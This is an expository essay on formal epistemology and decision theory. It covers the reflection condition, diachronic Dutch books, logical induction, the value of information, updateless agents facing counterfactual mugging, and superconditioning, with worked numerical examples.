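Skyrms then treats credences as prices. One ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in A is x, and a second pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in A is x and A is true. If tomorrow's credence is not x, both tickets are worthless. If it is x, they are worth $1 and $x. Either way, the second ticket will be worth x times as much as the first tomorrow, so to prevent arbitrage it must cost x times as much today, which is the reflection condition.

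This derivation assumes that all the bets eventually settle, perhaps on Judgment Day, as Skyrms suggests. He needs the same assumption to derive the ordinary laws of probability. The credence that one of two incompatible propositions is true must equal the sum of the credences in each, because their truth values will add in the same way on the day everyone learns the truth. An intuitionist, who doesn't assume that every mathematical question has an answer, need not accept that such a day will come, so her credences could be coherent without obeying the classical laws.

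The reflection condition allows many changes that conditionalization forbids. The die-roller may learn that her number is even and end up with credence 1/2 in a six, as long as she had no reason to expect this. Suppose she knew that an onlooker would gasp or groan at the die, and thought that after an even number her credence in a six was equally likely to end up at 1/2 or 1/6, depending on how the noise struck her. Those figures average 1/3, which was her original credence in a six given an even number. Demski's general principle is that if an agent is bound to learn whether E is true, her expected future credence in A given E should equal her present credence in A given E. He doesn't prove it and thinks it probably needs extra conditions.

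The condition also gives an agent a reason to prefer its later credences, because it already accepted them on the supposition that its thinking would lead to them. Before the agent facing Omega thought harder, it gave a 10% chance that the predictor was No-mega, and afterwards it gave 50%. If it was coherent beforehand, it already gave No-mega a 50% chance conditional on its thinking leading to 50%. Even if every other line of thought would have taken it to zero, the chance of ending at 50% could not have been above 20%, because 0.2 × 0.5 is already 10%.

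The argument does not apply to an agent that had never considered where its thinking might lead. It is also about what to believe rather than what to do, although under some further assumptions the same condition implies that an agent will never expect free information to make its decisions worse.

### Why Jeffrey conditioning is not enough

An agent can follow Jeffrey's formula at every step and still be incoherent. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that a jellybean is red, and is sure that looking at it by candlelight will change her credence to either 0.8 or 0.9. She will then update her other beliefs by Jeffrey's formula. But no weighted average of 0.8 and 0.9 equals 0.5, so a bettor can buy a ticket from her for $50 before she looks, which pays $100 if the jellybean is red, and sell it back to her afterwards for at least $80. As Skyrms notes, rigidity doesn't guarantee that an agent's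 current credence in the partition matches the expected value of her future credence.

He also identifies a case in which coherence does require Jeffrey's formula. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the bean is cherry-flavored if it is red and a 20% chance if it isn't. Tomorrow she will get uncertain information about its color, and the day after that she will learn the color for certain. She will learn nothing else in those two days. Her credence in cherry will end up at 0.9 or 0.2, so tomorrow's credence in cherry must be the average of the two, weighted by tomorrow's credences in red and not red. If her credence in red tomorrow is 0.6, her credence in cherry must be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, which is what Jeffrey's formula gives. The argument no longer applies if tomorrow's information might also tell her something about the flavor directly.

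Suppose she looks at the bean every evening forever, and her credence in red alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. Each change satisfies Jeffrey's formula, but her opinion never settles. Consider a ticket that pays $100 if the bean is red. A bettor who knows the pattern can buy it from her for $20 on an evening when her credence is 0.2, then sell it back to her for $80 the next evening.

 He makes $60 every two days.

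### When coherent beliefs settle down

Skyrms writes that "coherence entails convergence." Over time, a coherent agent's credence in a proposition forms a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's fortune in a series of fair games is also a martingale. A martingale that stays within fixed bounds converges with probability one, and credences always lie between 0 and 1. A coherent agent must therefore be certain that her credence will eventually converge.

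The standard version of this result allows a countably infinite number of bets, and it needs *countable additivity*. Suppose a proposition could be true in infinitely many incompatible ways, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Countable additivity requires the agent's credence in the proposition to equal the sum of her credences in each of those ways. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of subjective probability, refused to make this a requirement of rationality. Countable additivity rules out thinking that every whole number is equally likely to come up in some draw, which seems a permissible opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody could place and settle all the bets in the Dutch book argument for countable additivity. De Finetti's approach would allow only finitely many bets at a time, but Sandy Zabell recovered a version of the convergence result under that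 restriction.

A more serious limitation is that the "probability one" is the agent's own. She is certain that her beliefs will settle, but she may be wrong. Demski gives the example of someone who conditionalizes on tosses of a fair coin but is sure that its chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. She starts with credence 0.5 in each. Every head doubles the odds in favor of 2/3, and every tail halves them. Because the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time, her credences return to 0.5, and the next toss moves them to 1/3 and 2/3. Her beliefs never settle, although she gave this outcome probability zero.

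An agent who conditionalizes could repair her prior by allowing for every possible bias. That would handle the fair coin, but not a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on. Demski counts such cases against conditionalization, but the martingale result doesn't protect a radical probabilist any better, since she too could be certain of something false about the coin. One could fault either agent for failing to settle only by counting bets that aren't sure losses according to her own credences.

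### Drugs, drink and forgetting

The reflection condition is absurd as a requirement on every change of belief. David Christensen imagined someone who has just taken a drug that in an hour will convince him he can fly, without giving him the power to fly or otherwise affecting his mind. On the supposition that he will be 99% confident in an hour that he can fly, the reflection condition requires him to be 99% confident of it now. Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) gives a more familiar case, in which someone who expects to become sure after ten drinks that he can drive safely would have to hold that this future certainty will be correct.

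Forgetting causes the same trouble. Talbott considered a woman who ate spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. She has spaghetti about one night in ten, so in a year, when she has forgotten that dinner, her credence that she ate spaghetti on that date will be about 0.1. She would be foolish to lower her credence to 0.1 now.

All three are open to Dutch books. The man who took the drug will sell a ticket that pays $100 if he can fly for next to nothing, then buy it back for $99 an hour later, when the drug has made him nearly certain that he can. Even though he can foresee this, he is right to believe now that he can't fly. He would do better to prevent the second trade by giving his wallet to a friend than to change that belief.

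*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) describes how philosophers disagree about such cases. Some conclude that something is wrong with Dutch books over time in general, which would also discredit Lewis's argument for conditionalization. Others look for a difference between the two arguments. Christopher Hitchcock proposed that a Dutch book counts only if the bettor needs no knowledge that the agent lacks. This excludes the Dutch book in the spaghetti case, because after a year the bettor remembers the original bets and the woman presumably doesn't. It doesn't exclude the one in the drug case, because the drug leaves its victim's memory intact. Rachael Briggs argued that the bets against someone who violates the reflection condition may reveal only self-doubt, whereas those against someone who violates the laws of probability reveal incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of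 Philosophy describes her notion of incoherence as unclear.

van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. He went on to defend the reflection condition without relying on Dutch books.

Skyrms answered that changes like these are not learning, and that the condition applies only to changes the agent regards as learning. This removes the counterexamples but makes the condition less useful. If the agent counts a change as learning only when she is already willing to defer to its result, then the condition only requires her to be consistent with the trust she already has, and she can't use it to decide which changes deserve her deference.

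### Which process deserves trust

Demski gives a similar answer in terms of how beliefs come about. He treats an agent's credences as a sequence, with one set for each day. The sequence continues differently if she goes on thinking than if she takes a psychedelic pill. He says a radical probabilist trusts a sound process of thought rather than whatever she happens to believe next, and is willing to accept the next result of that process even though she can't predict it.

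She may also trust someone else's process. If she thinks a friend is better informed, her credence in A given that the friend's credence in A is y should be y. But two agents can be coherent and not trust each other. If someone replaced her credences tomorrow with those of a coherent stranger, she would have no more reason to welcome the change than if she had taken the pill.

When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski conceded that it didn't, but he considered it the sensible interpretation of them. He also admits that people have no clear specification of their own thinking, so they can't always tell whether a change continues it or disrupts it. For example, a student who comes back from a persuasive seminar with new political views may not know whether it developed her thinking or disrupted it.

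A commenter in a later exchange with Demski used this to object that the theory never specifies which process generates the sequence of credences the radical probabilist trusts. The theory therefore allows for the pill problem but doesn't solve it. The commenter added that checking whether a process is open to a Dutch book requires identifying its future results, and that the argument for the reflection condition assumes the agent can already bet on them. Demski replied that logical induction deals with all of this.

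### Logical induction

The definition of logical induction also has to specify which bettors the agent must be able to withstand. In a traditional Dutch book, the bettor knows the agent's credences but not how the world will turn out or what the agent will believe later. These limits on the bettor's knowledge are hard to maintain under logical uncertainty, because a bettor with unlimited computing power could work out every mathematical answer, and perhaps the agent's future beliefs too, and win every time.

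*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) limits the bettors' computing power. It describes a market that opens every day. First, a program that searches for proofs announces some newly proved statements. The reasoner then sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if its statement is true. These prices are the reasoner's credences. The bettors are traders who buy and sell at those prices, using any strategy a computer can carry out reasonably quickly.

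In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit over time while its possible losses stay bounded. A value is possible if nothing proved so far rules it out. A *logical inductor* is a computable reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit. To exploit the market, a trader can risk a fixed sum for the chance of unlimited gains, whereas a Dutch book requires a guaranteed profit.

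This stricter test yields stronger results. Consider a trader that buys one share in a statement whenever the price drops below 40 cents and sells it whenever the price rises above 60. If the price kept swinging between those levels forever, the trader would make at least 20 cents each time and never risk more than 40. The price therefore can't do that. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of levels, so a logical inductor's credence in every statement must settle, whatever the inductor believes about itself. Its prices must also be calibrated. If 90% of the statements priced at around 80 cents turned out to be true, another trader could buy them all and profit in the long run. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability.

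Garrabrant and colleagues supplied an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined trades would gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out. Those prices become its new credences. Demski stresses how little this resembles conditionalization. The algorithm finds one of possibly several points where many opposing pressures balance, rather than looking up how likely a piece of evidence was under each hypothesis.

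Logical inductors trust their own future beliefs, but they don't satisfy the reflection condition exactly, and a self-referential statement shows why they shouldn't. Let L be the statement "Tomorrow the inductor's credence in L will be below 0.5." If tomorrow's credence will be exactly 0.5, L is false, so today's credence in L conditional on that should be 0, but the reflection condition requires 0.5. If tomorrow's credence will be 0.49, L is true, so the conditional credence should be 1 rather than 0.49.

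*Logical Induction* therefore proves something weaker. Roughly, on the supposition that its later credence in a statement will be above some level p, the inductor's present credence is at least about p, with an error that vanishes in the long run. The supposition has a blurred edge, so it doesn't reveal on which side of p a very close credence will fall, and statements like L can no longer make trouble. (Trust of this kind also bears on whether an agent would tile.)

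Demski can now say that the agent trusts the sequence of credences its algorithm defines. A logical inductor doesn't have the same trust in whatever its computer outputs tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might corrupt the machine. The commenter was only partly satisfied. He pointed out that the inductor doesn't know this program is its own, and comes to trust it because it gives reliable results, as it might come to trust any other program. Demski agreed that this was a philosophical problem and set it aside. He also thinks that two logical inductors need not trust each other about statements that no proof will ever settle, even if one has thought for much longer. Choosing an algorithm therefore still involves choosing whose later opinions to trust.

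The commenter also doubted that Dutch books contributed anything substantive to the theory, since one has to decide what an agent could realistically know before deciding which bettors count. Demski answered that the researchers found the betting criterion first and the algorithm soon after, and that the criterion explains why the algorithm has so many good properties at once.

Those properties mostly concern the long run. A logical inductor can hold bad credences for a very long time before it corrects them, and an agent that meets Omega has to decide with the credences it has at the time.

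## When coherent beliefs lead to consistent choices, and when they do not

An agent who satisfies the reflection condition trusts the credences she expects to have tomorrow. If she also trusts the choices she will base on them, she could stay consistent over time by acting on her latest beliefs, without keeping a fixed prior. A theorem about the value of information makes it possible to say when she can do this.

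### Why free information should not hurt

The walker values taking her umbrella at 5 and a dry walk without it at 10. If her credence in rain is x, leaving it at home is worth 10(1 − x). B(x) is the value of the better act at that credence. At 0.6, she should take the umbrella, so B(0.6) is 5.

Before she sets out, she can check a forecast for free. She expects her credence in rain to become either 0.9 or 0.3, and thinks these equally likely. At 0.9 she will take the umbrella, which is worth 5. At 0.3 she will leave it, which is worth 7. Checking first is therefore worth 6 on average, while deciding now is worth 5.

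Different numbers could shrink this advantage to nothing but could not reverse it. On a graph against her credence in rain, the expected utility of each act is a straight line. B follows whichever line is higher, so it can bend upwards but never downwards. Such a function is *convex*, and the average of a convex function over several points is never less than its value at their average. If Q is the credence she will have after the forecast and E stands for the average she expects, then

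E[B(Q)] ≥ B[E(Q)].

The right-hand side is the value of acting now, because the reflection condition makes her present credence equal to E(Q). The left-hand side is the value of learning first.

She needs the reflection condition a second time to treat the left-hand side as what she now expects to get from checking. The 7 is the value she will assign to leaving the umbrella if her credence in rain falls to 0.3. She should now expect to get 7 in that case only if she now thinks that rain has a 30% chance given that she ends up at 0.3. Suppose she thinks the forecaster is guessing and rain has a 60% chance whatever he says, but she knows that he will sway her anyway. Leaving the umbrella after a good forecast is then worth only 4 by her present credences. Checking is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5, so she would do better not to check.

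I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, for agents who conditionalize. Leonard Savage had proved a version in 1954, and according to Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey had sketched one in unpublished notes in the 1920s. In Good's proof, an agent who acts now picks a single act and averages its value over all the possible results of an experiment. An agent who waits for the result can pick a different act for each one. Since she could also pick the same act every time, she can't expect to do worse by waiting.

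Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to agents who use Jeffrey conditioning. In Skyrms's explanation, the argument treats the credences an agent might end up with as the possible results of the experiment. Someone about to look at a cloth by candlelight may be unable to describe what she will see, but she can still consider the possibility that she will end up 80% confident that the cloth is red.

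Skyrms then observed that the theorem doesn't require Jeffrey's formula either, only a version of the reflection condition that also covers ranges of credences. The theorem therefore applies to someone who is only going to sit and think. In an example from Maher, a person who doesn't know the square root of 289 may expect that, if she thinks long enough, she will settle on a number and be right to trust it.

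### From information to plans

The same reasoning applies to plans. Let a plan π assign an act to every complete set of credences q that the agent might have tomorrow. By her credences today, the plan is worth

V(π) = Σ P(q) · [Σ P(w given q) · U(π(q), w)],

where the outer sum runs over the possible credences q and the inner one over the ways w the world might be. P(q) is her credence that she will have the credences q tomorrow. If the reflection condition holds, P(w given q) is just q(w), so

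V(π) = Σ P(q) · [Σ q(w) · U(π(q), w)].

The expression in brackets is now the expected utility she will give the act π(q) tomorrow if her credences are then q. Her choice of an act for one q affects no other term in the outer sum, so she maximizes the total by maximizing each bracket separately. By her credences today, therefore, no plan is better than choosing tomorrow whichever act looks best to her then.

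The walker has four plans:

| Plan | Value if she reaches 0.9 | Value if she reaches 0.3 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always leave it | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Take it at 0.9, leave it at 0.3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Leave it at 0.9, take it at 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The third plan is the best, and the walker will follow it if she waits and acts on her new credences. An updateless agent with the same starting credences would choose it too. Unlike that agent, she can forget her old credences as soon as she has new ones, and she doesn't need a formula for getting from one to the other. In problems like hers, the reflection condition keeps choices consistent with the best initial plan without a fixed prior.

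The condition must hold for all her credences, however, not just her credence in rain. Suppose that instead of checking a forecast, she will talk to one of two friends, each equally likely, and that either one will leave her credence in rain at 0.5. One friend is anxious and exaggerates the danger of rain, so she now thinks the chance of rain is only 0.3 if she ends up at 0.5 after talking to him. The other is carefree, and she thinks the chance is 0.7 if she ends up at 0.5 after talking to him. These figures average 0.5, so her credence in rain, given that it will be 0.5 tomorrow, is 0.5. Tomorrow she will know which friend she talked to, so her best plan is to leave the umbrella after talking to the anxious friend and take it after talking to the carefree one, which is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6. But tomorrow her credence in rain will be 0.5 either way, so both acts will seem worth 5 and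 she will have no reason to follow the plan.

The derivation also assumes that the agent's utilities stay the same, so it doesn't cover the person who plans to wait an extra week for $200 but then takes the $100. Even when an agent's utilities stay fixed, her later choices can differ from her plans because of her beliefs or how the payoffs work.

### Distrusting one's later beliefs

Suppose an agent's credence in A is 1/3, conditional on her credence in A being 2/3 tomorrow. Tomorrow someone will offer her an even-money bet of $30 on A. If her credence is 2/3 then, she will value the bet at 2/3 × 30 − 1/3 × 30 = $10. By her present credences, the bet is worth 1/3 × 30 − 2/3 × 30 = −$10 in that case, so her best plan is to decline, but tomorrow she will accept.

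An updateless agent would decline, because it would still evaluate the bet by its original credences. An agent who acts on her latest beliefs has to restrain herself in advance, as Ulysses did. In Skyrms's description, Ulysses thinks the rocks are dangerous even if he comes to believe otherwise, so he tries to avoid the song's influence and makes sure he can't act on it if he fails.

Ulysses could also make himself formally coherent by becoming certain, before he sails, that the rocks are safe given that he hears the song. On hearing it, he would conditionalize, believe the rocks were safe, and sail into them. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, notes that this only moves the problem earlier, because the switch from his original credences to the doctored ones would still be unexplained. Skyrms agrees with Maher that rationality doesn't require coherence in every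 case.

An agent can also violate the reflection condition without any conflict between her plans and her choices. Maher imagines a bet on a coin toss that pays $1 for a correct guess and costs $2 for a wrong one. A drug would make the agent certain of heads or certain of tails at random. The bet she would then make is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −$0.50 by her present credences, so she should not take the drug. She could instead talk to Persi, who she thinks has a 90% chance of telling her the right answer. He would also make her certain, which is more confident than she now thinks she should be. But the bet she would make after talking to him is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70, so she can plan both the conversation and the bet. If a wrong guess cost $20, her plan and her choice would conflict, because she would now plan to decline the bet but would accept it after talking to Persi.

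Slight distrust therefore causes only limited inconsistency. Briggs (2009) showed that an agent who is nearly certain she will conditionalize should come close to satisfying the reflection condition. Her later choices will then conflict with her plans only when the difference in value between the acts is small compared with what is at stake.

### Payoffs that depend on the plan

In the counterfactual mugging, the agent's beliefs are coherent. She starts with credence 0.5 in heads and expects to learn for certain how the coin fell. Her initial credence in tails, conditional on her later becoming certain of tails, is 1. The same is true for heads, so the reflection condition holds exactly.

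The payoffs cause the trouble. The derivation assumed that what the agent gets depends only on the world and on the act she takes there. But if the coin falls heads, Omega's payment depends on what she would have done on tails. The value of her plan is

V(π) = 0.5 · U(π(tails), heads) + 0.5 · U(π(tails), tails).

Her planned response to tails appears in both terms, so she can't maximize them separately. Once she knows the coin fell tails, she considers only the second term and refuses to pay.

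She can't fix this by improving her beliefs. To keep counting the $10,000 after she sees tails, she would have to give weight to a world she knows is not actual. The reflection condition concerns only what she should believe about the actual world, and it requires her credence in heads to fall to zero. The updateless agent gets that weight from its prior, so the reflection condition cannot replace the prior in the mugging.

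Even free information can harm such an agent. If she could give Omega a binding answer before the scan and before hearing how the coin fell, she would agree to pay, and the game would be worth $4,950 to her. If she hears the result first, the game is worth nothing to her.

Skyrms describes a similar case for evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If her predictions are right 90% of the time, an evidential agent takes only the opaque box and expects $900,000. The experimenter then offers a free look inside the opaque box, and says that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. After looking, the agent would take both boxes whatever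 was inside, so the agent expects only 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 from looking and declines the offer.

A causal agent would take both boxes anyway, so it has no reason to refuse. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds generally for causal decision theory, provided that the information is free and affects only the agent's view of the world. Schwarz finds the argument hand-wavy and suspects it is fallacious. The mugging doesn't meet these conditions in any case, because an agent who waits for the coin to land loses the chance to influence Omega's prediction by committing before the scan.

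A plan can affect payoffs even when no one predicts a future act. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain from drinking. A person who knows she will reason this way can hardly intend at midnight to drink. She isn't uncertain about anything that matters, so a better theory of belief would not help her.

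### Revisions nobody foresaw

The derivation for plans adds up the credences that the agent thinks she might have tomorrow, so it can't determine what she should do if she ends up with credences she never considered.

This is a problem for the agent that first gave a 10% chance of meeting No-mega and then, after thinking harder, gave 50%. Suppose it does this thinking before it meets any predictor. If it had foreseen that more thinking might move it to 50%, and had trusted that thinking, it would have planned to refuse Omega in that case, which is the better policy at 50%. If it never considered the possibility, it has only its old policy of paying, which it chose when it thought No-mega unlikely.

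Dropping that policy is dynamically inconsistent, since the agent once judged it best. But the agent who accepts the $30 bet on A would have paid in advance to stop herself, while the agent facing Omega had no reason to prevent or welcome the change. It had no opinion about whether it should change its policy if it came to give No-mega a 50% chance.

Skyrms's version of the reflection condition lets an agent prepare roughly for such revisions. For example, the agent can think that if further reflection moves its credence in No-mega to between 40% and 60%, then the chance of meeting No-mega is in that range. But an agent that has never conceived of a being like No-mega has no credence in it, and no credence about what its future credence will be.

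A fixed prior doesn't automatically help either. If an updateless agent gave probability zero to every world in which some situation arises, its plan for that situation normally doesn't affect the value of its policy. If its prior doesn't include the new possibility at all, the calculation leaves it out. The agent can still follow its old policy, but it never compared that policy with the alternatives it can now see.

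### Seeing the Dutch book coming

Dutch books seem to give another reason for dynamic coherence, but Isaac Levi and Maher objected that an agent who knows how her credences will change can foresee the loss and decline to bet.

For example, the die-roller who breaks rigidity loses $5 overall if she takes the bettor's three bets before the roll and then, if the number is even, buys a ticket on a six from him for $30. She can work this out beforehand, so it seems she should refuse the first three bets.

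Skyrms replied that if she refuses the first three bets and the number is even, the bettor can still offer her the $30 ticket, and by then she will think the price is fair. But the ticket is worth only $20 when the number is even, according to her credences before the roll. She has a 50% chance of making this $10 mistake, so refusing the first three bets costs her $5 on average, the same as accepting them. The bettor can even make her prefer the sure loss by paying her a few cents for each bet, since she collects for at least three bets if she accepts and at most one if she refuses.

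His threat is credible. If he started with her credences and conditionalizes, he will value the ticket at $20 and gladly sell it for $30. If the die-roller could choose her updating rule before meeting him, she would therefore choose conditionalization, which reduces her expected loss to zero.

Skyrms's reply assumes that the bettor can't decide before the roll never to bet and then stick to that decision. If she could, she would lose nothing. Agents who act on their latest credences are vulnerable to Dutch books over time, but an updateless agent can stick to such a decision because it scores every bet by its prior. By that score, any policy that guarantees a loss is worse than never betting, so nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent's choices, however strangely its opinions change.

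One could also treat the bettor as a dramatic device that reveals a deeper inconsistency, as Skyrms does in *Coherence*, following Ramsey. The inconsistency here is that the die-roller has committed herself to two different prices, $20 and $30, for the same conditional bet on a six.

Some philosophers reject the argument anyway. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, objects to inferring what a person should believe or prefer from how a rational person would behave over time. Rescorla contends more narrowly that an agent who violates the reflection condition isn't exposed to a "sure loss", properly understood, even if the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

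### Whether a rational agent must keep to its plans

Much of the older debate about dynamic consistency concerns agents who don't maximize expected utility. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Suppose such a person has an 89% chance of getting nothing and an 11% chance of getting to choose between the certain million and the gamble. Beforehand, planning to gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning to take the million gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, so she plans to gamble. But if she does get to choose, she takes the million. She departs from her plan even though she has learned only that she gets to choose, and has updated on that correctly.

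Peter Hammond concluded that an agent is irrational if her preferences violate expected utility theory. In his view, only the consequences of her choices should matter, so she should choose at a later stage as she would if the problem had begun there. If she must also carry out her plans, she has to maximize expected utility. Etchart (2002) answers that such arguments rest on further assumptions, usually unstated, that one can reasonably reject. Without them, an agent can be dynamically consistent, carrying out the plans she makes, and still not maximize expected utility.

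Mark Machina rejected the assumption that an agent should ignore risks that are already over. He imagined a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it. The coin favors her daughter. If the mother ignored that toss, she would want to toss again, and she would never hand over the treat. Instead she tells her son that he had his chance. Similarly, the person who planned to gamble can take into account the 89% chance of nothing that she has already faced, and still prefer the gamble.

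An agent who judged her options as parts of a whole prospect, including the branches that did not occur, would also pay Omega. To judge them this way, she would have to keep using the original probabilities after the coin landed, which would require something very like the updateless agent's prior.

An agent who uses *sophisticated choice* predicts what she will later want to do and picks the best plan that she expects to carry out. The argument for this is that she can't control her later choices just by wishing, so she should treat them like any other fact about the future. A sophisticated agent who expects to take the certain million may pay someone to remove that option. She will sign the contract that penalizes refusal if she knows in advance that she might meet Omega, but she will refuse to pay if she first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

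Edward McClennen argued for *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts the best plan and then sticks to it because she adopted it. She can carry out the plan she wanted without the resources a sophisticated agent uses to bind herself. McClennen defends this on practical grounds in *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book, as a solution for agents whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory. Rabinowicz (1995) says resolute agents adapt their preferences to their chosen plan, and thinks a person can combine this with sophisticated choice.

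McClennen and David Gauthier went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that a rational person acts on whichever way of deliberating best serves her concerns, even when it leads her to an act that doesn't serve them. Someone who deliberates resolutely can sincerely intend to drink the toxin and so get the million dollars, so on their view she should drink it. Critics find this hard to accept, because by the afternoon the money is in her account and she gains nothing by making herself ill. The same objection applies to paying Omega.

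Michael Bratman's defense of planning is more cautious. He thinks agents are under a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and he asks whether the agent would later regret abandoning it. This gives someone tempted to spend her retirement savings a reason not to, because she will regret it. It gives much weaker support for paying Omega, since an agent who refuses on tails keeps her $100 and may have nothing to regret.

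Resolute choice also requires a plan that the agent has actually made, and in Nesov's story she never made one. To argue that she should pay, one has to say that she should carry out the plan she would have made, and then decide which credences she would have used to make it. An agent with an actual plan still has a problem if her credences can change in ways she didn't foresee. The agent that greatly raised its credence in No-mega had chosen its policy using a figure it now regards as a mistake. If that mistake counts as a flaw in the plan, Bratman's principle no longer gives the agent a reason to follow it.

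## Whether every change of belief hides a larger fixed prior

A defender of the fixed prior can argue that the agent facing Omega never abandoned its prior. When the agent thought harder and raised its credence in No-mega from 10% to 50%, it may have been conditionalizing on something missing from its own list of propositions. Its real prior would then be larger than the one it could state. If that larger prior never changed, an updateless agent could keep using it to choose policies.

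In 1982, Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved a theorem that makes this reply precise. It states when a change of credence can be represented as conditionalization in a larger probability space. Philosophers call this *superconditioning*. If an agent has finitely many possibilities to consider, a change of credence can nearly always be represented this way.

### Adding the missing evidence

Let p be an agent's credences before a change and q her credences afterwards, over a finite or countably infinite set of worlds w. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates the theorem. Some larger space turns the change from p to q into conditionalization exactly when there is a constant B such that

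q(w) ≤ B · p(w) for every world w.

If there is such a B, one can build the larger space by hand. Split each world into a version in which a new event E happens and a version in which it doesn't, and set

P(E given w) = q(w) / (B · p(w)).

The condition on B keeps this number from exceeding 1. A world with p(w) = 0 also has q(w) = 0, so we can leave it out. Multiplying the number by p(w) gives P(w and E) = q(w)/B, and summing over all worlds gives P(E) = 1/B. Dividing the first result by the second gives P(w given E) = q(w), so an agent who conditionalizes on E ends up with exactly the credences q.

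The condition is also necessary. If conditionalizing on some E produces q, then p(w) is at least P(w and E), which equals P(E) · q(w), so B = 1/P(E) satisfies the inequality. For example, evidence with a prior probability of 1% can multiply a credence by at most 100.

With finitely many worlds, a suitable B exists unless the agent has raised some credence from zero. With infinitely many, there are other exceptions. Suppose she is guessing a positive whole number, and her credence in each number n changes from 1/2ⁿ to 1/(n(n + 1)). None of her credences started at zero, but the ratio of new credence to old grows without limit as n increases, so no evidence with a positive probability could have produced the change.

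For the agent whose credence in No-mega rose from 10% to 50%, B must be at least 5, so the missing evidence had at most a 20% chance of arriving. The reflection condition gave the same limit. If the agent had given No-mega a credence of zero, or had never conceived of such a being, the theorem would not supply a larger prior.

The extra event is essential. Shattuck and Wagner (2022), in *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot*, build on work by Zalán Gyenis and Miklós Rédei about which new credences an agent can reach without adding one. The agent may use Jeffrey conditioning on any partition of her own propositions except the finest, since the finest would permit every change. Suppose the die-roller moves from 1/6 on each face to 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.25. Any coarser partition puts at least two faces in the same member, and Jeffrey's formula would multiply their credences by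 the same factor. Her six factors are all different, so she can't have used a coarser partition. Gyenis and Rédei showed that almost all new credences are unreachable this way when there are finitely many worlds, and Shattuck and Wagner proved similar results for countably many. In a larger space, conditioning on one new event with a probability of 2/3 is enough to produce the die-roller's change.

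### One change of belief, opposite policies

The theorem does not determine a unique B. When the observer glances at a cloth in dim light and moves from 50% to 80% confident that it is red, p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.8, 0.2). The smallest B that works is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and every larger number works too.

Now suppose a reliable predictor asks the observer for $100 if E holds. If E fails, it pays her $120, provided that she would have handed over the $100 had E held. This example isn't Diaconis and Zabell's or Huttegger's. It is a calculation from the theorem, with three possible values of B:

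| | B = 1.6 | B = 2 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E if the cloth is red | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Probability of E if it isn't | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Probability of E | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Credence in red if E holds | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Credence in red if E fails | 0 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Value of the policy of paying | −$17.50 | +$10 | +$98 |

With B = 1.6, paying is worth −100 × 0.625 + 120 × 0.375 = −$17.50, so an updateless agent with that larger prior refuses. With B = 10, paying is worth −100 × 0.1 + 120 × 0.9 = $98, so she pays. Her decision changes where P(E) is 6/11, or B is about 1.83. The observer started at 50% and ended at 80% in every column, so her actual beliefs about the cloth are consistent with either policy.

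The same freedom is harmless in virtual evidence. Demski notes in *Radical Probabilism* that likelihoods of 60% and 40% change an agent's credences in the same way as 3% and 2%. The probability of the evidence is then only the factor that makes the new credences sum to 1, and he says it isn't clear what else a probability would mean for an event outside the agent's space. But the freedom matters for an updateless agent, because the probability of E determines how much weight she gives her actual situation relative to those she might have been in.

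In ordinary problems, however, the choice of B makes no difference. Suppose the observer only has to decide whether to buy the cloth, and what she does if E holds has no effect on what she gets if E fails. Her decision after E then contributes P(E) times its expected utility under q to the value of her policy. Changing B rescales this contribution by the same factor for every act, so under every version of the larger prior, the best act is the one that looks best by her new credences.

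She would have done that anyway. Superconditioning therefore gives a definite answer in problems where the agent could manage without a prior, but not in problems like counterfactual mugging, where the updateless agent relies on her prior.

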